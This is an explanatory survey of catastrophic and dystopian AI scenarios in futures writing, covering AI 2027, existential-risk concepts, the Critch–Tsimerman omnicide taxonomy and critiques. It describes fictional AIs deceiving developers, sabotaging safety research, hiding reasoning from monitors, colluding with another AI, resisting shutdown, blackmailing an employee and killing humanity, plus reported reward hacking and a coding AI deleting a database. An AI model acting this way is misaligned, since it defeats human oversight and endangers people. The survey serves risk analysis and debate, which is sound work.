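# Catastrophic and dystopian scenarios for advanced AI in futures writing

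## What is futures writing about AI, and what makes a future catastrophic or dystopian?

Futures writing about artificial intelligence (AI) consists of forecasts, essays, policy studies, academic papers and fiction about how the world may change as AI systems become more capable. Much of it deals with bad outcomes: human extinction, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, an economy in which most people are not needed, or suffering on an enormous scale. Its basic unit is the scenario, a detailed account of one possible future. Futures researchers disagree about what counts as a scenario. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a widely cited guide to the field, includes predictions because many practitioners do, and notes that early developers of the method such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have rejected that use.

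### Kinds of text

A dated scenario forecast narrates a sequence of dated events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example, and follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from 2025 onwards. A threat-model essay argues for a causal mechanism without dating events. Jan Kulveit and colleagues wrote one in 2025 about what they call gradual disempowerment. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI systems take over work and economic decisions, fill the culture with machine-made content and run the state bureaucracy, until institutions no longer serve human interests.

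An institutional foresight study presents several possible futures for officials who have to plan under uncertainty. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), produced for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five. An expert taxonomy sorts dangers without committing to one story, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) does. Futures writing also includes novels, such as Ann Leckie's Imperial Radch trilogy, which imagines an empire whose warships are AIs that control captured human bodies as soldiers.

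*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares the strengths and weaknesses of such sources. Novelists can imagine freely, but they have to entertain, and nobody holds them to account for a misleading future. They also tend to give AI a body, because audiences find a robot easier to follow than an algorithm. Specialists supply careful arguments from their own fields, but their predictions have a poor track record. Group exercises bring in more perspectives, though the results depend heavily on who takes part. Avin also borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the habit of attending only to the utopian and dystopian extremes.

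These genres overlap. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described *AI 2027* as "rigorously researched science fiction", and Hendrycks and colleagues included invented stories in their taxonomy to help readers picture each danger.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

*Scenario types and techniques* sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computing researchers use scenarios, calls these types predictive, explorative and normative. In writing about AI, they mostly appear as forecasts, warnings and recommendations.

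A forecast claims that something is likely, so later events can count against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027* and that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". A warning claims only that something could happen and would be bad enough to prepare for. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a warning. They ask what could go wrong and say that some of their catastrophes are incompatible with one another, which a single forecast could not allow. A recommendation describes a future worth aiming for. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* and labelled it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, the United States and China strike a verified deal that holds back superintelligence until 2040.

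Readers confuse the three even when authors label their work. Axios' *First look* (2026) called *AI 2040* a "new warning" in its headline. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Some readers also suspect forecasters of trying to bring about what they describe. In the online debate *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a commenter answers a critic by quoting a footnote in which the forecasters deny this and say they hope their story does not come true.

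Whether a scenario is a forecast, a warning or a recommendation determines which objections are relevant. Evidence that AI is progressing more slowly than expected weakens a forecast. It weakens a warning much less, because a warning fails only if the harm could not happen or would not be serious. A recommendation fails if nobody could carry it out or if the result would be undesirable. For example, one reader of *AI 2040* objected that the plan leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. That objection is about political feasibility and depends little on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive.

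Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, go further, advising officials to use even forecasts mainly to structure planning. Their report, largely drafted by language models under human direction for the research organisation RAND, compares the task with defence planning, in which planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does not know whether any particular action would change that chance. They add that forecasts affect AI development itself, since optimistic ones attract money and talent to it. Some scenarios grow into a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a future society and its technology that guides what institutions do. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that the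 leading imaginaries of AI narrow policy debate to extreme cases.

### Existential catastrophe and dystopia

The usual terms for the worst outcomes come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as a threat to end Earth's intelligent life prematurely or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a threat is realized. It must be "crushing" in severity, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life, and it must affect all or almost all future generations. The world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people but do not qualify, because humanity still had a future afterwards.

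Bostrom sets these outcomes apart mainly because of a calculation. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Bostrom states that this assumes lives usually have positive value, their values add up, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to merely possible people will reject the figure. Bostrom replies that other moral outlooks also condemn such a catastrophe, including the philosopher Robert Adams's view that people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project.

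Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and the mistake can't be corrected. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

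Toby Ord, another philosopher, uses a simpler scheme. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' article on *The Precipice* gives Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes by the kind of world that remains:

- **Extinction** leaves a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse** leaves a world without civilisation. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes a disaster that brings down civilisation and ruins the environment as well.
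- **Unrecoverable dystopia** leaves civilisation standing but "locked into a terrible form".

These definitions depend largely on timing and permanence. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, at the latest when the universe runs down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. A dystopia is a society that survives but in which life is lastingly bad or unfree. Many dystopias could still end through revolt, reform or defeat. A dystopia becomes an existential catastrophe only through lock-in, when nobody within it can reverse it. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom draws a parallel with individuals, counting a lifetime in prison as a "terminal" harm alongside death.

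Some existential catastrophes, however, would not look dystopian. Bostrom's category of flawed realisation includes a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient of value, and a rich machine civilisation in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential catastrophe is therefore partly evaluative. Whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a matter of fact, but calling a future flawed requires a judgement about what is worth having, so two readers can agree on every event in a scenario and still disagree about whether it ends in catastrophe.

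### Superintelligence and misalignment

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. This is a stricter standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers or users did not intend. It does not require malice or a malfunction. Developers often train a system by rewarding results they can measure, which may differ from the results they want. Özcan and colleagues describe a mild case in one of their scenarios, where AI agents practise tasks graded by automatic checking programs and learn to trick the checker instead of mastering the task. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term proxy gaming for the dangerous version, in which a system pursues a flawed objective to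 an extreme. Greater intelligence would not by itself correct the goal. Avin cites the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical argument that any level of intelligence is compatible with a wide range of ultimate goals, including ones people would find foolish.

Authors differ on whose goals an AI must share to count as aligned. The Centre for Future Generations treats alignment as solved once a method reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for humans to give accurate feedback. Avin writes of aligning AI with humanity's best interests. An AI that faithfully enforced every order of a dictatorship set up by its developer would be aligned by the Centre's definition but not by Avin's. Solving alignment in the Centre's sense could therefore leave the risk of tyranny unchanged.

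### Comparing scenarios

Readers can compare scenarios from very different sources by asking who or what causes the harm, whether it comes suddenly or gradually, and what people lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy sorts catastrophic AI risks by cause. Malicious use is the intentional cause. Their historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and they fear that AI could help such a group design a pathogen. The AI race is a structural cause, in which companies and armies hand control to unsafe systems because they fear falling behind, even though none of them wants the outcome. Organisational risks are accidental, like the disasters at Chernobyl and on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rogue AIs, whose goals diverge from human ones, are the internal cause. In practice these causes overlap. For example, a company in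 a race may skip safety checks and so release a rogue system. The taxonomy is most useful for choosing remedies, because different causes need different ones, and a law against misuse would not address a race.

Jedlička contrasts conventional accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones in which humans gradually lose influence. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 account combines the two patterns, with lesser harms building up for years and weakening society until a chain of events brings it down. In a sudden scenario, the writer has to explain how AI gains enough power before anyone can react. A gradual scenario gives people time to notice, so the writer has to explain why they don't prevent the disaster. Jedlička complains that authors let society slide into it without meaningful opposition.

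The Centre for Future Generations also uses speed, but it means the speed of AI progress. Its second axis is how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025. It listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with 20 experts from outside the AI industry. The result was five scenarios, each with more than one ending:

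- The Plateau, in which AI progress stalls
- Big AI, in which a few firms dominate
- Arms Race, between the United States and China
- Diplomacy, in which a major AI incident slows development
- Takeoff, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves

The Centre assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and counting the bad endings would be misleading because of how it chose which futures to include. It left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did so because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because a benign outcome is unlikely. The scenarios also show that harm can come quickly even when progress is slow. In one ending of The Plateau, called Decentralised Mayhem, a group strips the safeguards from a downloadable model in December 2027, and by early 2028 a wave of automated hacking has overwhelmed shops, logistics networks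 and town governments.

The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios, ranging from conquest by AI to a surveillance state that bans AI research. In the benevolent dictator scenario, a superintelligence runs the world and has abolished disease, poverty and crime, but people live under constant surveillance and have no power to shape their collective future. Some readers find this attractive and others find it appalling, which is a good reason to record each kind of loss separately. People can lose their lives, their freedom, their influence over the economy, culture and the state, or their welfare, and a scenario may involve only one of these losses.

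The table gives the typical answers for the main families of scenario. Individual authors depart from them.

| Scenario family | Who or what causes the harm | Sudden or gradual | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover (AI systems gain lasting control against humanity's will) or omnicide (the killing of all or almost all humans) | Misaligned AI, or people using AI as a weapon | Usually sudden | Lives, or freedom and influence if people survive |
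| Stable totalitarianism (total rule that lasts for many centuries or for ever) | A ruler or small group with obedient AI | Either | Freedom |
| Gradual disempowerment (AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state) | Competition, with no one intending the result | Gradual | Influence, later perhaps welfare and lives |
| Economic collapse caused by AI's success | Many separate decisions to automate | Months to years | Welfare |
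| Diffuse manipulation (influence on beliefs and choices with no single controller) and other accumulative risks | Many systems and users | Gradual, perhaps with a sudden end | Influence and freedom |
| S-risk (suffering on a scale far beyond any in history) | Malice, conflict or indifference | Either | Welfare, possibly including that of artificial minds |

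## How do scenarios of sudden mass death unfold?

In the most detailed scenarios of sudden mass death, the killing follows a longer process in which people hand their work, armies and decisions over to AI systems. *AI 2027* follows that process month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the choices of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Their story branches into two endings. In the race ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, humanity survives, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI.

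### Automating AI research

OpenBrain, the fictional American company that leads the field, builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research because its managers expect each system to help them build the next one sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

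| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-defined coding problems very quickly but does badly at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in larger numbers | Carries out most of the company's research | 10 |
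| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human, in every single copy | 50 |

These speed-ups are much smaller than the number of AI workers might suggest. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Progress on algorithms only quadruples, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its normal pace, so a tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress only about fivefold (half of 10 plus half of 1 is 5.5). Even so, the story reaches superintelligence in December 2027.

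The early dates are based largely on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of coding tasks AI systems can handle, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that the doubling would keep getting faster. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, notes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a steady seven-month doubling would not produce AI able to work alone for the length of a human career until the mid-2030s. Much of the disagreement about dates is about which of these trends will hold.

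The title gives the authors' most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human coders. A median falls later than the most likely year when a forecast allows for long delays, since AI could arrive decades late but only a year or two early. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI coding had advanced faster than it expected. By that November, the team again expected an AI that matches human researchers to arrive in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

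### Misaligned goals and the discovered deception

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. DeepCent, China's leading AI company in the story, then stays only a few months behind OpenBrain, and American officials see any delay as helping China.

Meanwhile OpenBrain's systems are becoming misaligned. The company first trains them to predict text, then to behave as honest and harmless assistants, and then to succeed at long, difficult tasks. The last stage gradually undoes the one before it. Training rewards good results, but outside fields with checkable answers, such as coding, it rewards a report that only looks honest as much as an honest one. Agent-3 learns to stretch the meaning of "honest" wherever honesty gets in the way. It also learns to gather information and resources, because these help with almost any task, and in time it pursues them for their own sake. Agent-3 still mostly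 does what people tell it. Agent-4 receives far more of this training, understands that its goals differ from the company's, and secretly works against it. Its goals are to continue its research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid losing power or being shut down.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as a guess and say that researchers have no consensus about which goals such systems would develop. They do point to early signs of the mechanism. For example, OpenAI researchers caught one of their models cheating its grading system, partly with the help of the phrase "let's hack" in its reasoning.

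Agent-3 and Agent-4 don't give themselves away like this, because they no longer reason in words but pass long lists of numbers back to themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that a company might want this because the lists can carry more information. Today's language models choose each word or piece of a word from about 100,000 options, so each choice carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A list of several thousand numbers could carry more than 1,000 times as much, but people can't read it. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

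OpenBrain discovers the deception in September 2027. It uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4, and Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been subtly sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover during tasks that give it no reason to. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and each anomaly could have an innocent explanation. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Managers hesitate because DeepCent is two months behind.

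In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The members disagree about whether the warning is strong enough to justify giving up the American lead, and the story branches at their decision.

### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4, whose main job is to design its successor, builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Older systems monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is on its side and the others are too weak to follow its work.

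Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It advises OpenBrain's managers, then members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose not to give it the power to talk anyone into anything. They think the story would work even if Agent-5 lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe it is safe.

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries let their AIs run special economic zones, where human workers and robots build factories that produce more robots. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. The two AIs have different goals, but they have already agreed to support each other against humanity. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed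 system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs, though both governments believe it will serve the people of their countries.

At first, medicine cures most diseases, poverty ends and people who have lost their jobs receive a luxurious basic income. Consensus-1 delays its attack because waiting makes success more certain. By 2030 its factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and people are in the way of further expansion. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

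The sudden deaths follow a gradual loss of control. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The attack comes two and a half years later, and for most of that time the world seems to be getting better.

### Could people defend themselves?

Buterin largely sets aside the dates and disputes the final step. He argues that the story gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly where it is today. Yet the story also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a civilisation with such medicine should be much harder to kill with a disease.

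His example is a set of defences that researchers are already developing. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and modest strengthening of the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he estimates is enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. He admits that these measures would not cover every weapon in the scenario and that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position and a lot to lose.

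Buterin names three conditions for this defence to work:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run the world's physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

He considers the first a matter of political choice. On the second, he is more optimistic than most security experts. He expects software developers to use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it, which would eventually give defenders the advantage. He adds that if even millions of superintelligent AIs could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. On the third, he proposes that people use personal AI systems, running on their own devices, to check what more powerful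 AIs tell them.

The best reply comes from the race ending, where all three conditions fail before the attack. The only rival superintelligence has merged into Consensus-1. Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity in 2027, and by 2030 AI has captured governments and the media. Most people think researchers have solved alignment, so they see little reason to defend themselves. Deterrence also fails, because it only makes Consensus-1 wait until it is nearly certain to win.

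This reply makes the scenario depend more on politics than on biology, because it requires that no other company or country has an independent AI capable of helping defenders. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind at the start of the story, but the later parts of the race ending follow only the leading American and Chinese systems. A reader who thinks several other powerful AIs would still exist in 2030, and would not all join the same conspiracy, has good reason to doubt the ending.

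The disagreement matters for policy. If nobody can defend themselves against the leading AI, the most important task is making it benevolent, and a careful company might be right to race ahead of careless ones. Buterin thinks this strategy could make people less safe, because it removes the rivals who could respond if the winner is misaligned. He wants AI capabilities to spread more widely, though he also supports slowing superintelligence development.

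### Physical limits and the unpredicted path

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how a misaligned superintelligence could arise, but only two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but questions whether, how and why it would kill nearly everyone. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that an attacker would struggle to prepare a coordinated global operation without anyone noticing. Kaveh thinks these scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer that a clever enough hacker could take over.

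In *AI 2027*, the AIs build their factories openly over about two years, with government permission, private investment and large numbers of human workers. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with the conversion of civilian industry during the Second World War. They also note that a car factory today takes less than a year to produce cars weighing about as much as the factory itself, which suggests that a robot economy could reproduce itself about as quickly.

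Kaveh still has a strong point about speed. If a million robots a month at the end of 2028 doubled once a year, output would reach about 2.8 million a month by mid-2030 (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). American factories already build about a million cars a month. That would be a huge robot industry, but hardly enough to cover prairies, icecaps and parts of the ocean with factories and solar panels. The ending therefore needs much faster growth. The scenario does project that doubling times will fall, perhaps eventually to weeks, with the caveat that all of this is hard to predict. Slower growth would mainly delay the catastrophe, because the AIs in the story are willing to wait. Kaveh's doubt about a coordinated global attack is harder to answer, because the text describes the attack in only a few sentences.

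Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid such objections by not relying on a particular path. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building AI smarter than humans would almost certainly lead to human extinction. Briefly's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* lists the first steps of their argument: AI research produces superintelligent machines, and these machines develop their own goals. The remaining steps are that these goals would leave no place for humanity, and that people could not stop machines so much more capable than themselves.

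The usual analogy is chess, where someone facing a far stronger opponent can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will decide the game. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same comparison when they admit that they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than they are. They still described a specific strategy, because claiming only that the AI would find some way to win would have lost much of the project's value. Writing out the details made them think about particular committees, treaties and factories, and it gives critics specific claims to test.

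Kaveh rejects the analogy with chess, where the smarter player always finds a way to win, because the physical world imposes delays and material limits that no amount of intelligence removes. How much those limits matter depends on the routes available to an AI. If it could achieve its goals in many ways, showing that one of them is too slow would do little to reassure anyone. But if every route required huge amounts of material and years of visible preparation, people would have repeated chances to intervene.

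The two approaches can also be wrong in different ways. A detailed story is less likely than the general outcome it illustrates, because each added event might not happen. An error in *AI 2027* therefore does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares. But to support their claim that extinction is almost certain, they also have to rule out every way people might survive, including solving alignment, limiting what AI can do, or stopping an early attack.

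### The slowdown ending and AI 2040

In the other branch, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers to investigate. They isolate earlier copies of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its work. Because the copies can't communicate, they tell contradictory lies, and the researchers learn that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it wanted to use to control its successor. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

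The company replaces it with Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so it can't get far with a plot. It is also less capable, speeding up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. DeepCent starts to close the gap. To protect the lead, the US president forces five other American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent still catches up in December, though it has only a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power.

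By January 2028, the researchers have an aligned system, Safer-2, and by April its successors have reached superintelligence. DeepCent's AI, still misaligned, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of space's resources. Safer-4, the American superintelligence, truthfully reports the offer to the White House. The two sides sign a treaty. In 2030, an AI-assisted coup overthrows the Chinese government, and most countries join a world government under American control.

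Survival in this branch depends on a lot of luck. The researchers find a way to align their AI in about three months, under pressure from a rival that does not slow down. The safety evidence for Safer-4 comes mostly from AI systems, so the human researchers can't be sure it is sound. The Oversight Committee also has to give up its power voluntarily. If it refused, humanity would survive but live under a tyranny. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and that they do not endorse many of the choices in it.

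Their actual recommendation is *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios, its verified deal between the United States and China would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely. The plan allows about a decade for solving alignment, rather than the slowdown ending's few months, and it spreads power over the technology, which the slowdown ending concentrates in one American project. Spreading power would also reduce Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI.

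Life under the plan would still change very quickly. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan is meant to keep the process reversible so that people could correct mistakes. In the race ending, by contrast, within about two months of the committee's vote humanity has lost any realistic chance of changing course.

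### Who intends the killing?

In *AI 2027*, only the AI intends to kill people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers a wider range of possibilities. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask, "But how?" Their decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from intentional ones, then sorts the intentional ones by whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intended to kill.

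The five categories cover every possible case. Some cases could fit more than one, so Critch and Tsimerman place each case in the first category that applies, in the order just given. The AI category therefore contains only cases that fit none of the human categories. If a government began a war and a misaligned AI then used the chaos to kill the survivors, the case would fall under killing by a state in their tree.

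They also define intention broadly, so that someone who means to kill a few people and ends up killing nearly everyone has committed intentional omnicide. They take this from the criminal law doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer is also guilty of murdering bystanders. The intentional categories therefore include wars in which nobody wanted humanity to die out.

Their story of unintentional omnicide is an economic one, in which robots outcompete people until human food production collapses. The state story begins with economics too, but leads to war:

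1. Robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries depend less on trade with one another.
2. Each country has less to lose from a conflict and expects others to think the same way. Governments prepare for war, and each one's preparations alarm the rest.
3. Armies replace soldiers with drones, which governments defend as a way to save lives.
4. Drone fleets grow to tens of millions, too many for human operators, so AI systems take command.
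5. Political leaders who want to look tough program "red lines" into the fleets, which attack automatically when an opponent crosses one.
6. A small violation triggers an excessive response. That response crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the fighting spreads.
7. Leaders find it hard to stop the machines, and trying to do so makes them look weak. The drones keep fighting even as people die out, until a global war has killed almost everyone.

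The drones in this story follow the policies their governments gave them, and no AI rebels or deceives anyone, so alignment in the narrow sense of obedience would not prevent the catastrophe. Requiring a human decision before any counterattack might prevent it by interrupting the chain at the sixth step. The last step is the least convincing. Critch and Tsimerman explain why leaders would be slow to back down from a limited conflict, but fear of looking weak seems a poor explanation for continuing a war that is destroying their own populations. The step is easier to believe if the escalation happens too fast for humans to decide anything, or if leaders have lost the technical means to stop it.

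In the institution story, robotics companies come into conflict with governments. By 2029 the companies own robots that can mine materials and build more robots, so they no longer need the rest of the economy, and they can defend themselves. Governments feel threatened, but legislatures split along party lines and fail to regulate the companies. Employees begin to trust their employers' protection more than their country's. Those still loyal to the government resign, so the remaining workforce grows more and more hostile to it.

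Then foreign spy drones enter a company's site. The company destroys them and launches an unauthorised attack on the country that sent them. When the company's own government sends in the police, the executives try to distract the government with a secret cyberattack. The government traces the attack and responds with military force. Robotics companies elsewhere fear they will be next, and fighting breaks out between companies and governments in many countries at once. One company releases a biological weapon it has secretly developed, hoping to bargain for its employees' safety. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

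This chain depends on a much earlier failure than the state story does. Governments would have to let private companies acquire something close to an army and then argue about it for years. Critch and Tsimerman write that relatively authoritarian countries would take control of their robotics industries, so the danger comes mainly from countries that leave the industry in private hands. Limits on automated retaliation would help with the state story, while preventing this one calls for early decisions about how much physical force a company may own.

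In the story about individuals, people commit atrocities for entertainment in realistic simulated worlds until talk of destroying humanity becomes normal. A few groups begin to actually want to destroy humanity, and they practise in the simulations until their plan works. In the AI story, a social media system that learned from human behaviour acquires a human-like wish to survive. It bribes and intimidates an employee of another company into handing over a more capable AI, and the two systems together announce that they have taken over the internet and many of the world's robots.

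That announcement starts a war in which a large minority of humans side with the AIs. The AIs' side wins, and the survivors live pleasantly under its rule until the AIs have built an economy that doesn't need humans. Then the AIs kill them. *AI 2027* also describes a period of comfortable life before the killing. In both stories, humans are safe only as long as the AI needs them or considers an attack too risky.

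Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely these scenarios are, and a complete set of categories is not evidence that each one contains a realistic danger. They also leave out solutions because, they argue, every method of preventing omnicide requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it, and they did not want to settle who that should be.

### How concrete are the scenarios?

Kaveh complained about vague endings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked more widely at how specific the literature is in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios that gave either a detailed sequence of events or a detailed argument about how AI could cause a certain outcome. Forty of these scenarios also fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions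 of losing control of AI.

Only 12 of the 40 described a concrete outcome, meaning one detailed enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two involved engineered pandemics, and two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four covered a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

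All 12 scenarios would cause more than $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold that Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. They call anything smaller a "deviation", such as the recent case in which a coding AI deleted a company's database against instructions. Eight of the scenarios involve what they call bounded loss of control, which causes great damage but can eventually be contained. The four extinction scenarios involve strict loss of control, from which nobody could recover.

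The test is less informative about extinction scenarios than it seems. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate because the outcome is so clear. An author can therefore pass the test by stating that everyone dies, even if the events just before that, which Kaveh wants authors to explain, remain vague. The researchers also wanted to measure how hard each disaster would be to stop, but they used the same cost estimate for this as for its severity. Their chart therefore can't show whether some scenarios would be severe but brief, or mild but impossible to end.

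Stix and colleagues suggest two reasons why extinction scenarios are less common than scenarios about containable disasters. Writers may struggle to tell a clear story with so many unknowns, or there may be few ways for AI to kill everyone. The first reason would mean that the literature understates the danger and the second would be reassuring, but counting published scenarios can't show which is right.

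## How could AI make a tyranny permanent?

People could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still lose their freedom permanently. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* avoids this only because a small committee chooses to give up its power. The worst case is stable totalitarianism, in which total rule lasts for many centuries or forever. No regime has achieved this, and the argument that AI could make it possible starts with why the tyrannies of the twentieth century ended.

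### What ended past tyrannies

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the problem in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He distinguishes totalitarian governments from ordinary dictatorships by their attempt to turn people into willing servants of the state through terror, censorship and control of the economy. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand less of their subjects and have lasted longer.

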